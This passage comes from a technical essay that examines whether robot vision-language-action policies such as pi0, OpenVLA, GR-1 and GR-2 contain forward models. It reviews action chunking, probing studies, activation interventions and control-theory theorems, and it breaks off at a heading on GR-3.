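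The usual reply is that copying typical trajectories is enough, and the equation is compatible with this. A network can learn the left side directly, without computing anything on the right. If operators who start 20 centimetres from a cup tend to close the gripper at around the twentieth action, the network can learn that regularity from the recorded actions alone. It has to adapt the trajectory to the scene, but this skill is closer to what neuroscientists call an inverse model, which turns a goal into commands.

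Even the right side is not quite a forward model, because the operators could see what was happening, so their actions responded to events as well as causing them. If an operator swerves left at the fifteenth action, the cup has probably moved left, but π0 generates its actions in advance, so a swerve in its output is no evidence that the cup will move. A network that fitted the recordings perfectly could therefore predict the wrong position for the cup when given π0's actions.

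When commands are target positions, as in π0.5, a chunk also serves as a forecast of future sensor readings, because joint position is one of the model's inputs. The twenty-fifth command, for example, is the position the arm should reach half a second from now. This forecast is just the command itself. The joint controllers compare the target with the actual position, but only to move the arm toward the target, as an ordinary feedback controller does. The policy never compares its old chunk with the new reading.

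Watching the robot would not easily show whether the network copies trajectories or has learned a forward model. If the motors slowed to half speed, a network that copied trajectories would close the gripper too early, and so would one that had learned a forward model of the faster motors. π0.5 often tries again after a miss, but it could do so by responding to the next image. A more informative experiment would force the first few actions to be unusual and check whether the rest of the chunk compensates for the resulting arm position.

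In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report indirect evidence for copying. They studied two policies without memory, trained on demonstrations with stationary targets. They moved the target after the robot had started moving and measured how far the planned grasp moved with it. At the start of one task, a 10-centimetre shift in the target moved one model's planned grasp by an average of about 8.9 centimetres. After 48 actions, the same shift moved it by only 0.6 centimetres, although the model had new images showing the target in its new place.

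Park and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations. At the start, the same arm position appears with targets in many places, but later each arm position appears only with the target the arm was heading for. The network therefore uses the arm's position to identify the trajectory it is on and continues it.

Copying would be expected to produce this result, but the result may not carry over to π0. The two models were world-action models, and π0 was deliberately trained on some lower-quality demonstrations that included mistakes and recoveries. The experiment also tested how the models responded to a moved target, not what they expected the arm to do. Still, it shows that robots can produce fluent chunks while relying heavily on familiar trajectories, so chunking alone is weak evidence of a forward model.

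### Two repairs that don't predict observations

Black, Galliker and Levine's method, real-time chunking, removes the pause between chunks by computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. With π0.5 this computation takes about six control steps, during which the robot carries out six actions from the old chunk in place of the first six from the new one. If the new chunk followed a different strategy, the arm would jerk.

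The program solves this by fixing those six actions to the values that the robot is certain to carry out and generating the rest to fit. This is similar to "inpainting", in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph. At each flow-matching step, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what remains of the old one and adjusts the velocity to reduce the difference. If the robot has carried out 25 of the old chunk's 50 actions when the calculation starts, the first six actions of the new chunk have full weight in the comparison, the next nineteen have gradually less, and the last 25 have none.

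Black, Galliker and Levine tested this with π0.5 on six real two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds didn't slow the robot's progress through the tasks, but a robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay grew.

π0 lacked a list of the commands that will take effect between the image and the new chunk, and real-time chunking supplies one. The list is rather like an efference copy, and a network could use it to work out where the arm will be, but the adjustment only compares commands with other commands. Black, Galliker and Levine acknowledge that the policy can't know what will happen during the delay. They also contrast their method with model predictive control, a planning technique that requires an explicit model of the dynamics and that they consider hard to apply in unstructured settings.

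In *Leave No Observation Behind*, Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) restored feedback within the chunk by adding a small network that runs at every control step, leaving the large policy unchanged. The network takes the newest observation, the action planned for the current step and that action's position in the chunk, and outputs a correction to add to the action. To train it, they ran the large policy on recorded demonstrations and had the small network learn to predict the difference between each planned action and the operator's actual action.

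They tested this on a set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. With 40 actions per chunk and a delay of ten steps, the success rate rose from 64.4% to 84.2%. With 50 actions per chunk and no delay, it rose from 72.2% to 81.6%, so outdated images seem to substantially reduce a policy's success rate even when the network computes instantly.

In the LIBERO version, the small network also receives the whole planned chunk and features that the large policy computed from its earlier observation. Together with the present view, these inputs give it nearly everything it would need to separate changes the robot caused from external ones. The only missing input is its own earlier corrections, so its record of what the robot did is slightly wrong. However, it is trained only to produce a better action, which an ordinary feedback rule could do without predicting anything.

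### Is rolling the state forward a hand-written forward model?

VLASH, the method of Tang and colleagues, also computes the next chunk while the robot is moving. Instead of giving the policy the joint angles from when the calculation starts, it gives the ones that the robot should have when the calculation ends. If the robot is in state s₁ and will carry out a₁ and a₂ in the meantime, then for commands that specify changes in position

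s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂.

For commands that specify target positions, the estimate is just the last pending target. The policy receives this estimated future state with the current image, but nothing estimates how the scene will have changed.

Tang and colleagues found that existing VLAs rely mostly on images and make too little use of the robot's state, so supplying the future state was not enough. They fine-tuned the policy on examples that pair one image with several later states and the actions that followed each. Because the image alone no longer determines the correct actions, the network has to use the state.

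On one type of graphics card, VLASH cut the longest delay before responding to a change to 46 milliseconds, from 546 for a robot that pauses between chunks. In a ping-pong test, π0.5 returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with real-time chunking. Most of that gain probably comes from the quick calculation and the corrected state together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The equation for s₃ qualifies as a forward model because its prediction depends on the actions, and the policy uses that prediction to choose what to do next. The prediction also compensates for delay, as Wolpert and colleagues think forward models in the brain do. The equation should count even though an engineer wrote it by hand. Butlin and colleagues credited AlphaGo with a forward model, although its programmers had supplied the rules of Go.

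This is a very limited forward model, though. It assumes that the arm always does what the commands specify, so if the gripper is pressing against a table, the equation places the gripper inside the table. When the commands are target positions, the prediction is a copy of a command, which raises the same doubt as the delayed-camera robot that subtracted a remembered turn. VLASH never compares s₃ with the joint angles the robot later reports, so it can't detect a push or a change in how the arm responds. It also doesn't predict what the cameras will show.

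In one set of simulated tasks, Tang and colleagues replaced the addition with the simulator, which they ran forward under the pending actions to give the policy a nearly perfect forward model of the robot's body. With a delay of four steps, the policy succeeded 81.7% of the time, against 51.2% for a policy that received the outdated state. Predicting the state can therefore be very useful for control, but the simulator made the predictions here, not the policy.

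π0.5 with VLASH arguably meets the strict reading of AE-2, which requires a model of only some of the systematic effects of a system's outputs, but it does so through a single line of arithmetic about joint angles. Without VLASH, π0 doesn't compute such an estimate as a separate step, and the evidence from chunking doesn't establish that the network has learned to make one. On the permissive reading, π0 clearly has practical know-how about moving its arms. But O'Regan and Noë's version of that reading requires a system to detect when the relation between its commands and its sensors has changed, and π0 can't do this because it keeps no expectation from one chunk to the next.

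*CheckVLA* (2026) adds the missing comparison. Once the policy has committed to a chunk, a learned world model predicts how the observations should change as the robot carries out those particular actions. According to *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), the system rewrites the rest of the chunk when the actual observations differ substantially from the predictions. The world model is a forward model of sensory input that affects control at run time. Its errors point to changes that the robot's actions don't explain, but a large error doesn't identify the cause. The cup may have slipped, someone may have moved it, or the world model may have been wrong.

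## OpenVLA and the search for an implicit forward model

CheckVLA gets its predictions from a second network. A VLA might also learn to make such predictions itself, as a by-product of learning to act. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in the activations of OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model from researchers at Stanford, UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and the Toyota Research Institute. They concluded that OpenVLA contains an internal world model, meaning knowledge of how one state of the environment leads to the next.

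OpenVLA is simpler than π0. It takes one camera image and an instruction, and outputs seven numbers that specify a small movement and rotation of the robot's hand and what the gripper should do. It then receives a new image, but keeps no record of earlier images or commands.

### What the probes predicted

OpenVLA represents an image as a set of vectors, one for each patch of the image. Molinari and colleagues averaged these into a single vector, the scene embedding e, and trained probes to predict how it would change over the next K time steps:

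Δe = e(t+K) − e(t), for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30.

The researchers probed for the change in embedding because consecutive images are so similar that a probe could seem to predict the next embedding well just by repeating the current one.

The data were 400 episodes from LIBERO, 100 from each of its four task suites, with 66,931 time steps. For each step, the researchers recorded OpenVLA's activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 and averaged them over positions, as with the embedding. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on each layer and tested both on held-out data. The score is R², the share of the variation in Δe that the probe accounts for. Always guessing the average change scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best probes scored as follows.

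| LIBERO suite | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.334 | 0.515 |
| Goal | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
| Spatial | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.621 |
| Object | 0.183 | 0.320 | 0.551 | 0.667 |

The one-step scores, which are the closest to what a forward model of a single action would predict, are low. Molinari and colleagues found that the change in the embedding over one step is mostly noise, while changes over longer periods contain more signal. Scores did not improve much beyond 30 steps and fell after about 100. Linear probes beat the neural networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, although 400 episodes may have been too few to train the networks well.

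They locate the world model in the middle layers. For predictions 10 and 30 steps ahead, the best probe used layer 15 in three suites and layer 22 in the fourth, but for one step ahead it used layer 7 in all four. Probes on layer 30 did worst, perhaps because the last layers specialise in producing the output. This pattern is compatible with a forward model that helps to choose the action, since such a model would have to operate before the last layers, but it is equally compatible with a good description of the present scene.

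To test significance, they shuffled the targets, so that each set of activations was paired with the change from some other moment, and retrained the probe. They did this 100 times for each of the 123 probes, out of 128, that had scored above zero. No shuffled version had any predictive ability. This shows that the activations are related to what happens next, which most people would have expected, since an image of a gripper closing around a cup is informative about the next second of video.

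### What the baseline rules out

A probe can learn to make predictions by itself, so its success may reveal little about the network it is attached to. Molinari and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the scene embedding as it was before OpenVLA's layers processed it. The best probe on activations outperformed the best probe on embeddings for every suite and horizon, and most of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The comparison favored the activation probes, since the best one could come from any of four layers and could also use the embedding. At 10 and 30 steps, all the best probes used both activations and the embedding.

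Even if OpenVLA's activations won a fair comparison, something other than a forward model could explain the result. OpenVLA computes its activations from the image and the instruction, so they can't contain information about the future that those inputs lack. They can only make the information in those inputs easier for a simple probe to use. For example, the activations may encode the gripper's position, which averaging over patches tends to blur. They may also encode a partly computed next command. If they encode "move the hand left", a probe can learn from the recordings how images change when the hand moves left. The forward model would then be in the probe rather than in OpenVLA. A baseline that gave the probe both the embedding and the action would have tested this possibility.

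Averaging activations over positions is another concern, because it can discard nearly everything the robot needs to act even when the reconstruction has a high R². In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang compressed π0.5's activations and wrote the reconstruction back into the network while it controlled a simulated robot. When they averaged over the 50 action positions, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though R² was above 0.95.

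The comparison with an earlier version of OpenVLA seems even weaker. Molinari and colleagues found little evidence of a world model in v0.1, which they describe as an early checkpoint, and inferred that more pretraining helps a world model to emerge. But according to its model card, OpenVLA v0.1 is a separate model that the team trained for development. It uses Vicuña v1.5 instead of Llama-2 as its language model and has one image encoder instead of two. The two models therefore differ in much more than the amount of training, including in the embedding that the probes have to predict.

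Molinari and colleagues also tested versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. The activations had a smaller advantage over the embeddings in these versions than in the general model, which they take as a sign that broad pretraining matters. But fine-tuning adapts OpenVLA to the LIBERO tasks, so if a forward model were responsible for its skill at those tasks, the fine-tuned versions should show it most clearly.

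### A test that never changes the action

The larger problem is that the probes predict only what follows when the robot behaves as usual. The experiment never tests what they predict for a different action in the same scene. A passive predictor, which ignores the action, would therefore pass, just as it could predict the next view from a camera that always turned by 3 degrees.

Molinari and colleagues support their method with a theorem that assumes a fixed policy, so the observation determines the action and the scene evolves by a rule e(t+1) = F(e(t)), which does not take the action as an input. They treat the activations as a set of features and prove that a linear map on enough features, fitted to enough data, predicts any chosen quantity K steps ahead to any desired accuracy. They add, correctly, that model-based and model-free predictions coincide on data from this policy, but this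 weakens their inference that OpenVLA contains a world model. The theorem also applies to any sufficiently rich set of features, so it does not support a conclusion about OpenVLA in particular.

OpenVLA learned by behaviour cloning. Molinari and colleagues acknowledge this in their background section, but they class cloning as a special case of policy-based reinforcement learning. They describe OpenVLA as trained this way and present the result as evidence about policy-based reinforcement learning. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that VLAs of this kind get no feedback on the consequences of their actions, so a forward model in OpenVLA would be more surprising than one in a system trained by trial and error.

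There is also a simpler explanation for the high scores at long horizons. A network that registers how far the robot has got with a task can predict roughly what comes next, because demonstrations of the same task go through similar stages. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear probe can recover this progress from π0.5. They trained the probe to predict the fraction of time remaining at each moment of successful episodes. A monitor then raised an alarm when the robot's apparent progress fell behind the average schedule. In real-world tests, the monitor scored 0.78 at separating failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

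This monitor resembles a forward model in that it detects departures from what should have happened. But its estimate of expected progress comes from the average length of successful episodes and would be the same whatever the robot had just done. OpenVLA might encode progress in a similar way, and nobody has checked how much of the 30-step score would remain after controlling for progress.

The distinction matters for the safety application Molinari and colleagues propose. They suggest translating the probe's forecast into features a person can understand, so that the person can veto actions predicted to have bad consequences. If the forecast describes what usually follows a similar scene, it will be most misleading when the robot is about to do something unusual. Suppose the robot normally lifts a glass but is about to knock it over. The probe might still forecast a lifted glass, and the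 person would approve the action.

### Do competent agents have to contain a model?

Weak evidence from probes would be more convincing if theory guaranteed that a competent policy contains a model of its environment. Three results seem to offer this guarantee, but each either makes assumptions that OpenVLA doesn't meet or reaches a conclusion too weak for AE-2.

Conant and Ashby proved the oldest of these results in 1970, in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising the outcome's entropy. They showed that the simplest such regulator always gives the same response to the same state. By "model" they mean only this mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses.

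The theorem assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the system's full state, which a single camera image often doesn't reveal. Even where that assumption holds, the theorem doesn't show that a policy predicts anything, because any policy that always chooses the same action for the same observation is already a mapping of this kind. Even the simple cup-tracking robot would count as a model of the cup.

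Francis and Wonham's *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976) is about controllers that must cancel a disturbance or follow a changing target. Suppose an unknown weight pulls a robot's arm down. A controller that pushes in proportion to the error will leave the arm slightly low, because with no error it would stop pushing. The controller can remove the error completely by adding up past errors and pushing in proportion to the total, so that the push settles at exactly the force needed. This total can stay constant without any input, so it reproduces the behaviour of a constant weight. Francis and Wonham proved that a controller needs an internal copy of the disturbance's dynamics to eliminate the error completely and keep doing so when the machine's properties change slightly.

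In its standard form, the principle applies to linear systems and requires an exactness that nobody has shown for a VLA. OpenVLA also carries nothing over from one image to the next, so it cannot keep a running total. The model that the principle requires is also the wrong kind for AE-2, because it represents the outside signals that the controller has to cancel or follow, not the effects of the controller's own outputs.

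*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the result closest to what AE-2 requires. The paper considers an agent that can pursue a wide range of long goals, and shows how to use its choices to work out the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. These probabilities are a full forward model because they cover different actions in the same state.

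The method resembles asking the agent to bet. Suppose pushing a block topples it 70% of the time. Someone gives the agent the goal of pushing the block 100 times and toppling it either more than k times or at most k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. An observer can vary k to find where the agent switches, near 70, and infer the probability from that.

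If p is the true probability, n is the length of the goals, and the agent is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. With n = 2, the bound is 0.68, which is almost useless. Richens and colleagues also show that no such guarantee exists for agents that pursue only immediate goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, the probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other.

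A behaviour-cloned policy such as OpenVLA falls far short of this competence. Grant and colleagues cite tests by Zhou and colleagues in which moving the objects slightly reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% on all LIBERO tasks. π0 also scored 0%, and π0.5 reached at most 38%. Giving a policy an instruction it hadn't trained on reduced success to about 0% on every suite. OpenVLA also couldn't count how many times a block had toppled, because it has no memory. The theorem would apply more strongly to a future policy that could reliably carry out long, unfamiliar instructions.

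Even then, the theorem would show only that the agent's choices across very many goals determine a forward model, which an observer can reconstruct by querying the agent. It wouldn't show that the agent computes a prediction when it acts. This seems to satisfy the permissive reading of AE-2, or something near it, but not the strict one.

### A probe that receives different actions

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did vary the action. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces actions in chunks of eight, on a LIBERO task of putting two mugs on two plates. At 404 moments in the task, they saved the simulator's state and ran the policy's own chunk and 31 variations from it. This gave them 12,928 outcomes to learn from, including many that the policy would not normally have produced.

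Jeong and colleagues' probe used OpenVLA-OFT's activations and a candidate action chunk to predict how far each mug would move along each axis. A version that ignored the chunk reached an R² between 0.66 and 0.91. Adding an effect for each chunk that was the same in every state raised this to between 0.80 and 0.95, and letting that effect depend on the state raised it to between 0.90 and 0.98. The version that ignored the chunk did well partly because the activations determine the policy's own chunk, and the other 31 candidates were variations on it. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects.

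However, they gave the candidate chunk to the probe and not to the policy. The best probe has the form

predicted movement = zᵀ L S(u),

where z summarises the activations, S(u) summarises the candidate chunk u, and L is a matrix that they fitted to the outcomes. Suppose one entry of z is 1 when the gripper is holding the mug and 0 otherwise, and one entry of S(u) is the distance the chunk raises the hand. Multiplying them predicts that a 5-centimetre lift raises the mug by 5 centimetres if the gripper is holding it and by nothing if it isn't. That is a forward model, but OpenVLA-OFT contributed only a fact about the present. The knowledge of what lifting does is in L, which came from the simulator. The comparisons also lack a probe on raw camera features, so it isn't clear how much of the result depends on OpenVLA-OFT's own processing.

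In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues shifted the activations just before the final stage that converts them into actions. They used the probe to calculate which shift would, for example, raise a mug or bring the hand closer to it. The chosen quantity rose steadily with the size of the shift at 138 of 140 test states, and typically differed by about 1 centimetre between the largest shifts in either direction. This shows that the probe predicts the effects of altered actions well. But the shift works by making the policy output a different action, and the probe that predicts the effect is not part of the policy.

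Two of Jeong and colleagues' comparison conditions give more direct evidence about whether the policy uses an expectation, though they weren't designed to. If a controller used a forward model to aim for a certain height, making it expect a mug to end up too high should make it lift less. They tried a shift that raised the probe's predicted height for the same chunk. The two mugs ended up slightly higher, by a median of 2.1 and 5.5 millimetres, so there was no sign of compensation.

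Shifting the activations towards a greater present height lowered the mugs by about 2 millimetres, and shifting them towards a smaller distance between the white mug and its plate left the mug 11.3 millimetres farther from the plate. An ordinary feedback controller would respond like this, because it moves less when its estimate of the remaining distance is smaller. This is only weak evidence that the policy acts on its estimate of the present, because some other quantities gave the opposite result and a shift in one direction may alter several things at once.

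### Do interventions reveal a prediction that the robot uses?

Several groups have gone beyond probes by changing a VLA's activations and watching what the robot does. Häon and colleagues looked for neurons whose output favours related words, such as words for speed, and held groups of them at a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. Fixing "fast" groups moved the hand about 28% farther on average than fixing "slow" groups. They also compared low with high movements and slow with fast ones on a physical arm controlled by π0-FAST, a relative of π0. The simulation results show that concepts left over from language training can influence commands, but a neuron for "fast" could do this without representing where the hand will end up.

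Other studies use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them on five VLAs and identified 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. They also survey earlier work in which suppressing features linked to task events made OpenVLA and π0.5 succeed less often, and other features affected which object π0.5 chose. These features matter for control, but a feature for an event such as grasping may represent what is happening now or what the robot is about to do, and a policy can represent either without predicting what the cameras will show. The methods also may not transfer between models. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that simple linear probes recover action-relevant features well from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA.

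Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then gave the model a different scene and instruction and, at each step, replaced the model's activations with the recorded ones. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical robot, they moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, where the gripper closed on empty air or picked up another block.

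They describe what they found as a motor program tied to absolute positions in the workspace, which fits the earlier evidence that VLAs rely on familiar trajectories. The robot's failure to react to an empty gripper is weak evidence against a forward model, even though a robot that expected to feel or see a block there should have reacted. In the simulated test, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, its last two, at every action position and time step. This replaced nearly everything that determines the command, so even a policy with an excellent forward model could not have acted on a surprise. The replacement was also less effective in other models. Among steps that clearly favoured one task, the arm followed the recorded task at 57.0% in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% in SmolVLA.

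Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching, a more selective method. They gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 a corrupted instruction, for example "left" changed to "right", and then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought the predicted action back towards the demonstration. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but much less to rephrasing. Wulff and Cangelosi traced how an instruction affects the action, but didn't test whether the models predict the action's outcome.

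None of these studies shows a prediction inside a VLA that depends on the action and affects control. Some show information that predicts the future under normal behaviour, and others show activations that influence actions, but nobody has shown that the same activations do both and change with the action. OpenVLA therefore has the practical know-how that the permissive reading starts from, but it has not been shown to respond when the relation between its commands and its camera changes. There is no good evidence that it qualifies on the strict reading, but that doesn't show that it fails to qualify.

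OpenVLA would suit a better experiment because it produces the seven numbers of an action one after another. An experimenter could force the first number, which sets the hand's movement along one axis, and use a probe to test whether later activations encode a next image that has changed to match. The probe would have to be trained without those forced movements, because otherwise it might learn to predict their effects itself. The experimenter could then alter the encoded image while keeping the forced movement, and see whether the remaining six numbers change to compensate.

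## GR-1 and GR-2, trained to predict future frames

The probes of OpenVLA looked for forecasts that its training never required. A more direct approach is to train the network to make them. ByteDance did this with GR-1 in 2023 and GR-2 in 2024, two robot policies that output a future camera image as well as actions. RoboCat, another 2023 policy, also predicted both, but it was given its goal as an image instead of a written instruction and had no pretraining on video. GR-1 brought the idea to policies that follow written instructions, and many later models have adopted it.

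### How GR-1 makes its two predictions

*Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2023) introduces GR-1, a transformer with 195 million parameters, 46 million of them trainable. GR-1 receives the instruction and the last ten time steps of camera images and robot states, but not past commands. Each robot state gives the gripper's position and orientation and whether it is open.

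GR-1's input is a sequence that contains, for each time step, the instruction, the robot state, the image, some placeholders for a future frame and a placeholder for an action. The network fills in the placeholders, and small decoders turn the results into a frame and an action. Most transformers of this type let each position use information from every earlier position, but GR-1 prevents any position from using earlier placeholders. The predicted frame and the action therefore both depend on the instruction, images and states, but not on each other.

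The first stage of training involved no robot. Wu and colleagues took 800,000 three-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people handling objects, each with a short description. GR-1 received frames a third of a second apart and learned to predict the next one. In the second stage, it learned from robot demonstrations with the loss

L = L_arm + L_gripper + L_video.

The first two terms penalise errors in moving the arm and in opening or closing the gripper. The third is the squared pixel difference between the predicted and actual images, which are now three control steps ahead.

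### Does the predicted frame depend on the action?

The attention pattern settles this. The positions that produce the frame never receive the action that GR-1 is about to output, so the frame can't depend on it. Write h for everything GR-1 receives. It learns p(o'|h), which is passive prediction. Since L_video is a squared error, the lowest loss comes from predicting the average of the images that could follow:

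best frame = Σₐ π(a|h) E[o'|h,a],

where a stands for the demonstrator's actions over the next three steps and E[o'|h,a] is the average image that follows them.

Suppose 70% of demonstrators approach a cup from the left and 30% from the right. A pixel just left of the cup is black (0) in the 70% of images where the gripper covers it and white (1) in the rest, where the table is visible. The best prediction for that pixel is the average, 0.3, which is dark grey. The predicted frame would therefore show a strong ghost of a gripper on the left and a faint one on the right, whichever side GR-1 was about to choose.

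GR-1 predicts what a successful robot would see next. If every demonstrator approached from the left, its predicted frame would be sharp, but it would still show the gripper moving in if an experimenter replaced GR-1's command with one to stay still.

Keeping the arm still for several steps would change the predictions, because the recent images and states would show that it hadn't moved. But GR-1, like PaLM-E's policy, has no record of its commands, so it couldn't detect whether somebody was holding the arm back.

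The instruction does affect the predicted frame, which is enough for a world model under some definitions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, but it counts a language instruction as a high-level action. GR-1 might qualify under this definition, since "open the drawer" and "lift the block" should lead to different predicted frames. AE-2 is narrower, because it concerns the effects of a system's outputs, and GR-1's instruction is an input from a person.

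The attention pattern also prevents the predicted frame from influencing the action, so deleting the frame placeholders from the trained model wouldn't change any commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that video prediction can strongly guide the actions, but in GR-1 it can do so only during training, by shaping the weights that the two outputs share. Video prediction is therefore an auxiliary loss, a training objective whose output the robot doesn't need afterwards. On the strict reading of AE-2, GR-1's frame predictions fail on two counts, since they don't depend on the action and don't affect control.

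### What happened without the video objectives

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and coloured blocks. The robot gets five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before failing, over 1,000 such chains. Wu and colleagues trained GR-1 with and without each video objective. They did this with data from four desks, with data from three desks and a test on the fourth, and with a tenth of the data.

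| Tasks completed in a row (out of 5) | Four desks | Unseen desk | 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best comparison method | 3.06 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| GR-1, no frame prediction | 3.33 | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| GR-1, frame prediction on robot data only | 3.82 | 2.65 | 1.52 |
| GR-1, also pretrained on human video | 4.21 | 3.06 | 2.00 |

Both objectives raised the average in every setting, but they account for less of GR-1's lead than the headline results suggest. On the unseen desk, GR-1 completed the first task 85.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the best comparison method. The version trained without frame prediction completed it 82.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from something else in GR-1's design.

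The results for individual tasks hint at what GR-1 learned from the video objectives. With all four desks, these objectives raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points on average for lifting a block from the table, but by only about 5 for pushing a block left or right. Pushing right still had plenty of room to improve, since GR-1 succeeded at most 62% of the time. Wu and colleagues note that the tasks with large gains mostly involve grasping the correct block first.

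If the frame objective had taught a forward model, pushing should arguably have benefited a lot, because a pushed block's path depends closely on how the gripper touches it. Something else may have limited pushing, so this is weak evidence against a forward model. But the result fits the simpler explanation that video training helped GR-1 find the right block and reach it.

On a real arm, the version of GR-1 that predicted frames without pretraining did worse at picking and placing objects than the version that predicted none. Wu and colleagues suspect that its predictions were less robust. If frame prediction helped by teaching GR-1 the effects of its commands, the robot's own recordings should have been the most useful training data, because only they show those effects. But predicting frames in those recordings hurt performance until GR-1 had also been pretrained on videos of people.

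Wu and colleagues also varied how far ahead GR-1 predicts, using versions without pretraining. These versions completed an average of 3.61 tasks when predicting one step ahead, 3.82 at three steps and 3.67 at five. Wu and colleagues suggest that consecutive frames are too similar for the network to learn much from them, while distant frames are of little help in choosing the immediate action. Molinari and colleagues had a similar problem with OpenVLA, where changes over a single step were mostly noise.

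### GR-2 and the match between video and movement

*GR-2* (Cheang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) kept the two stages and increased the pretraining data from 0.8 million to 38 million clips. Most show everyday human activities, and some come from public robot datasets. GR-2 also represents each image as a set of codes from a fixed vocabulary, whereas GR-1 predicted pixels. This lets it assign probabilities to alternatives, so it could generate a sharp image of one approach to the cup where GR-1 would blend two. It outputs a short trajectory of actions rather than a single action.

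On a real arm, GR-2 succeeded in 97.7% of attempts across 105 tabletop tasks. In kitchens it had not seen in training, it succeeded in 71.7%, about twice GR-1's rate, and its average score on CALVIN rose to 4.64. In a test of moving objects from one basket to another, which included unfamiliar objects and crowded baskets, success rose from 33.3% to 79.0%. GR-2 differs from GR-1 in its data, image format and action output, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of more video.

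GR-2 again takes the instruction, recent images and recent robot states as inputs, and it outputs both the next image and the actions, so its frames are still passive predictions. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also lists GR-2 among models whose visual predictions are not conditioned on actions, and notes that researchers disagree about whether a world model needs such conditioning.

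Cheang and colleagues found that videos generated by GR-2 closely matched recordings of the robot doing the same tasks. They conclude that GR-2 acts to "replay" the predicted video, and that better video generation should therefore lead to better actions. If they are right, the video works as a plan, and GR-2 works as an inverse model by finding actions that carry it out. The match could also arise without either output influencing the other, because both imitate the same demonstrations. In either case, changing the action would not change the video.

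One GR-2 experiment suggests that video prediction can help a policy without teaching it what its commands do. To test the effect of model size, Cheang and colleagues pretrained four versions of GR-2, then froze the pretrained weights before training on robot actions. The frozen weights had been trained on videos of robots but not on commands, so they could not contain the relation between commands and movements. Larger versions still predicted video better and succeeded more often on the real robot.

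### What can other people's hands teach a robot?

There is a reasonable case that Ego4D clips teach a policy most of a forward model, even though the hands in them aren't the robot's and the clips contain no motor commands.

Much of what follows from an action is the same whoever performs it. A cup rises with the hand that grips it, and a drawer slides out when someone pulls the handle. Let m be the visible movement of a hand or gripper. If commands affect the scene only through this movement, a forward model has two parts:

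p(o'|o,a) = Σₘ p(o'|o,m) p(m|o,a).

The second factor, which relates commands to movement, is specific to the robot but often fairly simple. VLASH approximated it for joint angles by addition. The first factor, which relates movement to its effects on the scene, is harder to learn, but videos of people contain many examples of it. First-person video also shows the whole image shifting when the camera wearer turns their head, which is one of O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor contingencies. A policy pretrained on such videos could therefore start robot training with the harder factor already learned.

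One problem is that the network doesn't receive the coming movement m and has to infer it from the earlier frames, the description and what people usually do. When the description mentions picking up a cup, the person nearly always succeeds, so the network can predict well by inferring the intention, and the videos rarely show what follows a clumsy grip. People in videos also respond to what they see, as robot operators do. Someone wiping a table stops when it is clean, so a network could learn to predict a clean table even when the robot stops early.

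The larger problem is the second factor. Robot demonstrations contain the commands needed to learn it, but GR-1 is trained to predict both the action and the next frame from the history, not the frame from the action. Even if GR-1 learned the first factor perfectly from human video, its later training would not require it to learn the second. Without the second factor, GR-1 has no basis for distinguishing the gripper movements it causes from external events, such as a door swinging open. The same is true of head movements in the human videos, since no commands accompany them.

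The objection seems decisive for GR-1 as built. The argument for human video is more convincing as a claim about what the pretrained network could become, because an engineer could add the command as an input and train the network on robot data to predict the command's effects. Wu and colleagues offer a more modest explanation, which describes passive prediction quite well. They think pretraining helps the robot understand what should happen next, given the instruction and its observations, and that this guides it towards suitable actions.

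### GR-3 drops the frame objective

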